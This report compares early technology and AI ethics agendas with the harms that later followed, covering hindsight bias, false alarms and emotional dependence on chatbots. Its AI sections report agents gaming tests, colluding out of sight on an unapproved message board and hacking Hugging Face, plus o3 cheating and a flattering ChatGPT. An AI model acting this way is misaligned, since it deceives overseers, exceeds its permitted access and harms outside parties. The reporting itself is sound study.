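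The other two warnings are weaker. In *Upside*, the lawyer Gary Reback argued that Microsoft could use its hold on personal computers to dominate electronic commerce. Judges later ruled against a different company over search and advertising, but Reback had identified the right mechanism, in which a product with many users attracts still more. His article appeared after Mason and the planners of the 1991 conference had drawn up their lists, but some warning was available even to them, because economists had published models of this mechanism by 1985.

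Block published his editorial in time for the social media task force to read it, but he did not explain how a social network's design might encourage compulsive use. Calling the editorial a warning that the task force ignored would give Block too much credit and judge the task force too harshly.

Classing an omission as selection means that the group knew about the issue and chose to leave it out. That choice may have been justified, as at Asilomar, where the organisers had a good reason to keep one short meeting narrow.

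Giving each agenda a single row also hides how much the answer varies within a case. For example, ignorance explains the omission of Myanmar much better than any bias among the attorneys general does.

### Distant futures and borrowed hype

Even where selection is the better explanation, it doesn't explain why one concern got attention and another did not. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) blamed speculation by ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. They would begin a sentence with an "if" about some remote technology and end it with a consequence that seemed to need attention now. For example, someone might say that if medicine could end ageing, withholding the treatment would be like murder. Soon, people who merely doubt that the research will succeed are accused of letting others die.

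Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not use on incredible futures while present developments need it. He did not object to forecasts that prompt people to check the evidence. When someone says that the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues, for example, the natural response is to ask whether the warming will continue and what could stop it.

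Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, makes a related complaint about "criti-hype", his term for criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims but presents the promised effects as threats. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he has also criticised researchers who denounce technology's harms in public but then study the latest hyped product instead of the ones already hurting people.

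Nordmann's explanation predicts that an agenda will contain too many remote problems and too few present ones, while Vinsel's makes the slightly different prediction that the harms listed in an agenda will resemble the claims used to sell the technology.

The 2006 robotics agenda, which emphasized humanoids over factory robots, fits both predictions. But Nordmann's explanation fits only that case well. The biologists at Asilomar did almost exactly what he recommends. They concentrated on experiments that people were about to do, so human genetic engineering dropped off their agenda because it seemed further off.

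The Human Genome Project also gives some support to Vinsel's explanation. People who feared that employers would reject workers because of their genes assumed that tests would predict illness as well as the project's promoters hoped. For most common diseases, the tests turned out to predict much less, which may be one reason employers showed so little interest. But some tests, such as those for Huntington's disease, do predict illness that well, so the fear did not come from hype alone.

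### The defence of looking ahead

Brey's answer to the charge of idle speculation is to make it more systematic. In the approach that Brey calls anticipatory technology ethics, an ethicist first uses methods such as expert surveys and scenarios to work out what might plausibly happen, then identifies the ethical problems, and then weighs them. The search takes place at three levels:

- the technology itself, as when people recognised early on that any kind of nuclear power would produce radioactive waste
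- a particular product, such as a phone app that automatically sends personal data to its maker
- a particular use, such as printing an illegal gun on a 3D printer

The levels differ in how much guesswork they need. People could foresee nuclear waste without predicting the design of a reactor, while the danger from printed guns depends on what buyers choose to do. Brey thinks forecasts are more reliable one to five years ahead than thirty, but admits that nobody has yet tested the current methods thoroughly, which leaves a large gap in the case for using them. Ethicists could start testing them by giving a group only the documents available in, say, 2006, and counting how many of the later harms of robots it lists. The group would have to be people who don't already know about those harms, and they are harder to find the better known the harms are.

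In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar challenges the idea that attention is a fixed quantity, arguing that whether concern about one problem reduces concern about another is an empirical question. He defends forecasts that extrapolate from existing technology and institutions, but concedes that earlier warnings could be too simple, such as the 2001 prediction that the internet would trap people in political echo chambers.

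The cases suggest that whether speculative work displaces work on more immediate harms depends on the time and money available. At Asilomar, discussing eugenics would have left less time for laboratory safety. The genome project's ethics programme had a budget that grew for years, so it could fund speculative work on altering human embryos as well as research on privacy. The embryo work later proved useful, which is good evidence for Michelfelder's argument in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (2011) that speculation lets people ask questions nobody would otherwise raise.

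### Recurring alarm about children

Another explanation starts with public fear. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston examined hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared many of them to alcoholics. The number of radios in the United States had risen from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940, but hardly any parents worry about radio now.

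Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology, usually because of its effect on the young. Politicians use the alarm but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. Before the scientists can give useful advice, people have started worrying about a newer technology.

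Orben's account closely fits two of the agendas, Congress's concern about pornography in 1995 and the attorneys general's concern about predators in 2008. The task force then had to rely on many outdated studies. Orben's account explains little about laboratories and factories, where the concerns didn't involve children or leisure.

It also creates a problem for critics of the 2008 agenda. Preston's charge against radio closely resembles the states' charge against Meta, so compulsive use could be the latest panic rather than a main harm that the officials missed. Orben is a party to this argument, having co-written the 2019 analysis that found only a tiny association between technology use and teenagers' well-being. The two cases differ in at least one way. A radio station broadcast the same programme to everybody, whereas a social media company can adjust what each child sees based on what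 has kept that child watching.

### Questions with no sponsor

Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues (2010) wrote about "undone science", meaning research that nobody funds or finishes even though people outside the usual institutions think it is needed. In a typical case, people who live beside a refinery may want to know what they breathe during a sudden release of gas, but official monitoring often produces a daily or yearly average. The study they want can go undone without anyone suppressing it, because no institution has a reason to pay for it.

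If this explains selection, agendas should be weakest on questions that would embarrass or bore the people with the money. Three of the cases fit:

- The organisers of Asilomar turned away a biologist who wanted to discuss who controls research, and nobody arranged another meeting on the subject.
- The genome project's ethics programme could not study whether the project deserved its money, and it did little systematic work on patents until 2004.
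- The social media task force had no funds for new research, and it never asked MySpace for its data on how sex offenders used the site.

This explanation could be made to fit any case, because there are always unfunded questions. It should count only when someone asked for the research at the time, as people did in all three of these cases. It fails for robotics, where government scientists had already studied the factory deaths and published their findings.

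So undone science fits three cases, the most of the four explanations. Orben's explanation fits two, as does Vinsel's if the evidence from the genome project counts. Nordmann's fits one. This ranking is based on only five agendas, which were not chosen at random, and adding nuclear power or pesticides could easily change it.

The record also suggests that people sometimes neglected a problem because they thought it was somebody else's job, as with biological weapons at Asilomar and commercialisation in the genome project. None of these scholars emphasises this more mundane explanation. The roboticists and the attorneys general may have made the same assumption, but no document confirms it. Unlike hype or panic, this mistake is easy to check for at the time. The genome group, for example, could have asked its colleagues whether they were working on commercialisation.

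## How prevention and hindsight distort the comparison

Even a good list of early worries can look bad when a critic compares it with the harms that followed. People may have prevented the harms on the list, and any short list will miss some harms through bad luck. Hindsight also makes it hard for the critic to imagine not knowing which harms would occur. Explanations such as undone science and recurring panics rest on the assumption that the agendas turned out badly, which this comparison alone can't establish.

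### How a good agenda can look like a bad one

Suppose a new technology might cause ten harms, and a committee can work on only five. It picks the five most likely, each of which has a 60% chance of occurring if nobody acts. The other five each have a 30% chance. The committee's work cuts the chance of each harm it picked to 15%.

| | Five listed harms | Five unlisted harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each without the committee's work | 0.6 | 0.3 |
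| Average number that would occur | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of each after the committee's work | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Average number that do occur | 0.75 | 1.5 |

On average, twice as many unlisted harms occur as listed ones. If the harms are independent, the unlisted ones outnumber the listed ones about 58% of the time, and the reverse is true only 16% of the time. A reviewer would probably conclude that the committee had worried about the wrong things.

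Yet the committee made the best choice available. Its work halved the average number of harms, from 4.5 to 2.25. If it had instead cut the risks of the other five by the same three-quarters, the average would have been about 3.4.

This illusion arises in the example only if the committee more than halves the risk of the harms it lists. Few of the concerns that the five older agendas prioritised could meet that condition, because break-ins, the commercial use of personal data and the grooming of children all became common anyway. Laboratory escapes and genetic discrimination are the main exceptions. Preventing the listed harms also does not excuse omitting others. Even if containment rules stopped many outbreaks, the organisers of Asilomar still left out gene therapy.

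### Telling prevention from a false alarm

The best way to find out whether a safeguard worked is to look at places or periods without it. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, but officials suspended the programme that December because some people developed a rare nerve disorder after the injection. By then about 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated.

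Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report. The vaccine cannot explain its absence from countries that had not used it, so the fear of an epidemic was a false alarm. That doesn't make the decision to vaccinate foolish, because as far as the experts knew, every new flu strain until then had led to a major epidemic.

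The same test gives the opposite result for the ozone layer. Scientists found a hole in it over Antarctica before governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, so there was real damage in the period without the safeguard. Slides from CHE (2013), the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, cite a United Nations estimate that the agreement avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures are rough because they depend on a model of a world without the agreement. Despite the observed damage, a 1994 book by Joseph Bast and colleagues treated ozone loss as an exaggerated fear.

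Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong, even in Italy and Russia, where people had done much less to prepare. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but Italians and Russians used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired. Repairs paid for in one country can protect people in another, which makes the original danger look smaller than it was.

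The years after the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA come closest to showing what would have happened without them. There have still been no outbreaks, which suggests that the fears about ordinary experiments were mistaken. This is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which remained under tighter control. The small number of lawsuits under GINA could mean either that the law prevented genetic discrimination or that the fears about it were mistaken.

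### How many hits luck would produce

A critic also needs to know how well a group would have done by choosing at random. Suppose there are 20 candidate harms, of which four later become main harms, and a group draws five from a hat. Its list will include one of the four on average (5 × 4/20). To miss all four, every draw has to come from the 16 lesser harms:

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28

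A random list includes none of the main harms in about 28% of cases, one in 47%, two in 22%, and three or four in 3%.

If each of six such lists has a 28% chance of missing everything, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.72⁶, or about 86%. Anyone who compares six technologies should expect to find a complete miss even if the groups had chosen their concerns at random, so one such miss is weak evidence that a group's method of choosing was flawed.

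Successes are almost as hard to interpret. Six random lists would include six of the 24 main harms on average, but about one time in ten they would include nine or more. If real groups scored nine, they might be 50% better than chance or just lucky. A score of 12 would be much more convincing, since random lists would reach it only about once in 300 times.

A longer list is also more likely to include main harms by chance. A group that picks ten of the 20 harms at random will include two of the four main harms on average and will miss all four only 4% of the time. The 2006 Roadmap listed dozens of problems, so it was bound to get some right. This is a good reason to give a group more credit for concerns it prioritised than for those it only listed.

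The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. If there were 40 candidates instead of 20, a random list of five would miss all four main harms 57% of the time. Critics also disagree about which harms were the main ones. The calculation therefore cannot score Asilomar or the Human Genome Project, but it shows that five or six cases can prove little.

### Judging the past after learning the outcome

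Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was. The classic evidence comes from a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003), which describes three experiments with students in Israel.

In one of them, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students weren't told how the event ended. Others read an extra sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as the true one, usually falsely. English-speaking students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

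Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Knowing that robots continued to kill factory workers may similarly make the 1984 safety alert stand out from other documents of that year.

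Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In another experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. The remaining experiment is the closest to judging an old committee, because students had to guess what other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil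 and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, for which the equivalent figure is about 55%.

Chen and colleagues also replicated a 1977 experiment on how surprising people find the results of scientific research, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But in 2026 Hartmut Blank and colleagues looked for hindsight bias among scientists judging research results and did not find the pattern they expected. In a passage quoted by the psychologist Mark Rubin, they concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". Fischhoff is more confident in his review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which covers studies that found the bias in many settings, including medical diagnosis, court cases and the writing of history, and reports that warning people about it has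 no discernible effect.

The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the task. In the 1975 experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the effect were the same here, a critic who thinks the biologists of 1975 had an even chance of foreseeing deaths from gene therapy should lower that to about one in three. The correction would be tiny if the effect were as small as in the Brazilian figures.

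Hindsight can distort our judgement of what a group should have known, but it is much less likely to distort our reading of what the group wrote. For example, Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering from the agenda in 1975, and later events don't change that.

### How famous failures become the evidence

People who write about past technologies tend to choose the cases that went wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 agendas missed their main harm, and that historians wrote about 60% of the misses but only 10% of the successes. Someone who read all of these histories would find 18 misses and 7 successes, and would think that 72% of agendas had missed their main harm.

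Every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) was one in which people had ignored a warning. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. A volume containing only ignored warnings can show how warnings get ignored, but not how often.

The choice of cases has produced a misleading pattern in at least one related debate. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union Law* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes two comparisons of European and American regulation. David Vogel looked at well-known issues and found that Europe had generally become more cautious and the United States less so. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared 100 risks and found that neither side was consistently more cautious.

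The five older agendas have the same weakness. Asilomar is famous partly because people have argued about it for 50 years, and the agreement with MySpace attracts interest mainly because of the later lawsuits against Meta. Few people who write about technology ethics mention the American aviation law of 1926, which introduced pilot licences and aircraft inspections to prevent crashes, which were indeed the main danger to passengers.

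### What experts expected of the internet

Larger collections of forecasts reduce this problem, because researchers recorded the forecasts before anyone knew which would fail. Elon University, which compiled the internet predictions of 1990–95, has also worked with the Pew Research Center since 2004 to survey experts. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisits what respondents said about eight trends between 2005 and 2011.

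| Subject | Expectation for 2020 | Situation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 81% thought the internet would enhance it | Evidence on both sides |
| Social tolerance | 56% doubted that the internet would greatly increase it | Deep political divisions in many countries |
| Governments | 51% thought technology companies would protect users from them | Companies resisted some governments and helped others |
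| Languages | 57% doubted that English would displace others | Most people online using their own language |
| Virtual reality | Some expected mainstream use | Slow growth |
| Work and private life | 56% expected few lines between them | Mass working from home during the pandemic |
| Mobile internet | 56% expected very cheap access everywhere | Billions of users, but far from everyone |
| Institutions | 72% expected much more efficient and responsive ones | Slow and uneven change |

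Vogels and colleagues reasonably conclude that many of the forecasts were accurate, but five of the seven majorities were between 51% and 57%, so the experts were almost evenly split on most questions. The two larger majorities made optimistic forecasts that now look doubtful.

The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had argued in 2009 that technology was making people smarter, told the researchers that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Many of the other experts missed it too, because they had been asked about intelligence.

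The 2004 survey asked more directly about harms. Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005), in *The Future of the Internet*, gave 1,286 people a set of predictions for the next ten years:

- 66% expected at least one devastating attack on the information network or the American power grid.
- 59% expected more surveillance through everyday devices.
- 48% expected extremist groups to grow as their members formed close ties online.
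- 32% expected most people to filter out political views they disagreed with, making consensus difficult or impossible.

The most popular prediction failed, since no attack on the scale the experts expected had hit the United States by the end of 2014. Defenders may have prevented one, or the experts may have exaggerated the danger. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures and the Islamic State's online recruitment showed that the forecasts about surveillance and extremism were broadly right. The experts were most sceptical about political filtering, which later became one of the most discussed harms of social media. They may have been right to doubt it in that form, because studies since then have found that most people still come across opposing views.

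Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages do not represent experts in general. They do suggest that informed people predict some harms correctly and others incorrectly, which is a weaker claim than that they miss the main ones.

Studies of technology forecasts disagree about their accuracy. The National Academies considered the errors large but did not give a success rate. Richard Albright (2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967, and found that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) judged forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 to be quite accurate, again with better results for information technology than for physical devices. These studies mostly tested whether forecasters could predict that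 an invention would exist. Someone could have predicted pocket telephones in 1967 without foreseeing how they would affect teenagers.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments had acted against dangers that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation. Most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation.

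They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. For each case, they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, and then individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
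| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms were the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long American delay in approving irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

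Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the percentage depends on how the uncertain cases are counted. If all 32 of them turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41%. If only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms count as settled, the share is one in eight.

The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. The scare that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse it for their children, but the scare does not count because no government banned the vaccine.

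Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more serious objection to an earlier version of the study. He argued that its criteria counted highly uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst plausible level of danger as a precaution, and the study sometimes treated such assumptions as facts. It also treated some statistical associations as proof of causation. With criteria like these, Cox wrote, researchers could fail to find false alarms even if there were many.

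Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification of the cases is partly subjective. In their favour, they began with examples chosen by people who wanted to prove that governments overreact, and even these included real dangers such as acid rain and second-hand smoke. The review is convincing evidence that many alleged false alarms were about real dangers, but it is weak support for the claim that false alarms are rare. Most of its cases also concern chemicals, medicines and food, where scientists can test a suspected danger more easily than a fear about privacy or equality.

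### How much of the mismatch survives

The groups behind the five older agendas had at least listed about 20 of the 38 concerns graded in the tables. The proportion ranges from six of seven for the internet to two of seven for recombinant DNA. These are not success rates, because a concern could be included either for appearing on an agenda or for causing harm later. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that early agendas usually miss what matters.

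The groups that asked the narrowest questions, the biologists of 1975 and the attorneys general of 2008, left out the most harms. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, because shorter lists include fewer harms. But both groups chose narrow questions, so chance does not entirely excuse them.

Allowing for hindsight weakens the case against the attorneys general in particular. Russian political manipulation and the sexual extortion of teenage boys, like incitement in Myanmar, look obvious now, but there is little evidence that American officials could have singled them out in 2008.

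The best-supported omissions are the three already attributed to selection rather than ignorance: gene therapy at Asilomar, commercialisation in the genome project's priorities, and deaths from factory robots in the Roadmap. Neither successful prevention nor hindsight can explain them away, because the warnings and the agendas were both written before the outcome was known.

Three out of five is still not an estimate of how often this happens. To get one, a researcher could list every official report on a new technology from one decade, draw 50 at random, and record the concerns listed in each before looking up what became of the technology.

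## Early AI agendas and AI harms up to 2026

Any judgment of the early ethics agendas for artificial intelligence (AI) is provisional, because the technology is changing fast and some of the dangers they describe may still lie ahead. Five texts from 2015 to 2019 show what researchers, companies and governments were worried about, and these concerns can be compared with the harms recorded up to late 2026.

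### What the five texts covered

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on a January 2015 conference. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. For the near future, the paper recommended research on jobs, autonomous weapons, privacy, liability for self-driving cars, and how to keep AI systems secure and under human control. For the longer term, it considered machines that outperform people at most mental tasks. Such a machine might resist being shut down, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. The paper compared research on this problem to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

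Elon Musk funded this agenda with a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter. In July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. One grant helped support Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered only accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

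| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot keep asking what is rubbish |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

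Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Later in 2016, researchers at OpenAI published an example of it from a boat-racing video game. Their program scored more points by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly than it would have by finishing the race.

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments, a criterion that favours dangers a programmer can reproduce on a computer. They also described privacy, fairness and deliberate abuse as urgent, but left them to other researchers.

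In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Beforehand, it asked participants for their views and drew up a list of possible principles. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reports that a principle needed the agreement of 90% of the scientists to be adopted. This rule favours concerns that hardly anyone disputes, since a principle that 85% of the scientists considered vital and the rest rejected would have failed.

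The Asilomar conference produced 23 principles. The text, reprinted in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), begins by calling for research on how to make systems do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked". Later principles cover privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and catastrophic risks. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow. They applied only when AI had caused harm or helped decide a court case, but he expected many of an advanced system's actions to be too subtle for people to notice.

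In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined deliberate abuse, which Amodei and colleagues had left out. Their report grew out of an Oxford workshop with specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They considered only intentional attacks over about the next five years. They excluded mass unemployment, competition that leads companies to neglect safety, and unintended harms such as biased decisions, which they thought had already received more attention.

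By 2019, enough organisations had published AI guidelines for researchers to compare them and see what they had in common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, including the Asilomar principles and the malicious use report. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States or Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one.

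| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

When the guidelines specified a harm, they mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Jobin and colleagues cite only two that mentioned psychological harm, from Australia and Singapore. (A count like this measures how common a concern was, not how seriously anyone took it, because a line in a company's statement counts as much as a chapter in a government report.)

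### Cyberattacks and fraud

The 2018 report was right about cybercrime and fraud. Criminals used to face a trade-off between generic emails, which take little effort to send to a million people but fool few of them, and messages written for one victim, which work better but take time to research. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off, and thought chatbots might eventually pass as real people in video calls.

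In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. This was about a year after the report's five-year horizon ended, but in 2019 criminals had used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to steal from a British energy company.

In 2025 the FBI received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, or about 4% of all losses reported to its internet crime centre. The true figure could be higher, because victims may not realise that a voice was fake, or lower, because some complaints may concern ordinary investment scams that merely advertised an "AI" trading program.

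Experts expected AI-assisted hacking to start well before it became common. In a survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 62% of people at a security conference thought attackers would use AI within 12 months, though nobody had yet documented a case. The clearest evidence came years later, in November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

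Several of the 2018 scenarios have not come true. There is no known case of an assassin hiding a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a minister's face, or of attackers making self-driving cars crash by altering road signs. These may turn out to be false alarms, but Brundage and colleagues presented them as illustrations rather than forecasts and warned that some might never happen.

### Agents that gamed their test

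The technical agendas correctly anticipated reward hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that they had communicated on an unapproved message board and jointly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

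The agents cheated in the same way as the cleaning robot, but on a much larger scale. According to Greenblatt (2026), they had found a general way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

It was not an isolated case. In 2025 testers caught an earlier OpenAI model, o3, cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at research-engineering tasks.

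Amodei and colleagues could predict such behaviour without unusual foresight, because a standard 2010 textbook already described a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt and so empties its bag on the floor to collect the same dirt again. The danger was familiar, as deaths from factory robots had been, but this time the researchers who set the agenda included it.

Still, neither of the two agendas covered the break-in. The AI hacker that Amodei and colleagues mentioned was one that a criminal had trained, and Brundage and colleagues also assumed a human attacker. At OpenAI, nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The 2015 priorities came closest, because Russell and colleagues had proposed research on "containers" for AI systems and on defending against attacks from inside them.

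### Discrimination

The ethics guidelines were right about unfair decisions. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A computer model that selected claims for checking treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. The model was only part of the cause, because much of the suffering came from harsh rules that made parents repay everything over small errors.

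Officials had been using this model since 2013. The guidelines therefore identified a harm that was already happening, which is easier than predicting one. The same is true of many studies of bias, because researchers could test systems that companies were already selling.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

None of the five texts paid much attention to emotional dependence on AI, which has become one of the most prominent harms, measured by deaths and lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed a close attachment to one of Character.AI's characters. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

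OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so we can't tell from this figure how many users became distressed because of the chatbot. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

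Experiments provide better evidence about cause, though not about rare tragedies. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it, but as with social media, lonely people may have used it more. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 3,500 people to chatbots that varied in how much they behaved like a friend. Over a month, people enjoyed the friendlier chatbots less and less but grew more attached to them, and heavy use did not detectably improve their mental health. However, Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression in a 2025 trial with 210 adults.

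People had warned of this harm for decades. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. How readily people confided in it alarmed him, and in 1976 he wrote that such programs could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The roboticists of 2006 listed emotional attachment to humanoids as a concern. In 2011 a British research council published principles that opposed deceptive robots designed to exploit vulnerable users, and Jobin and colleagues included these principles among their 84 documents. By 2015 millions of young people in China were talking to Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot, according to the *New York Times*.

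ELIZA was famous among AI researchers, so they had good reason to know of the danger. But they could not easily have foreseen how many people would have a fluent chatbot on their phone by 2025. Selection explains better than ignorance why the concern was missing, though ignorance helps explain why nobody thought it urgent.

One cause may be how the field does research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people were valuable, but those in technical fields tended to value them less, and many lacked the time, money or participants to do them. Testing only the model can reveal that it cheats, but finding out whether users become attached to it takes weeks of observing them. The survey cannot show what researchers were thinking in 2015, and people interested in such studies may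 have been more likely to take part.

This miss is also linked to the field's best prediction. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method that Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed in 2017 as safety research. People often rate flattery highly, so a chatbot can score well by telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it was too flattering. Researchers in 2016 had used the example of a robot that hides from a mess to describe the same mechanism, which can make chatbots harmful companions.

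### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has made or altered. Brundage and colleagues worried about fake videos of politicians, but none of their scenarios involved sexual images. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who was putting actresses' faces into sex videos, as the news site Motherboard reported in December 2017. In February 2018, the month Brundage and colleagues published their report, Reddit banned the forum where people shared these videos.

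Only a few weeks remained to react, but the report was still being updated, since it includes synthetic faces from a paper of late 2017. It also sorts attacks into threats to digital, physical and political security, and the sexual humiliation of a private person doesn't fit easily into any of these. Specialists in online abuse might have noticed this, but their field was not among the main ones at the workshop.

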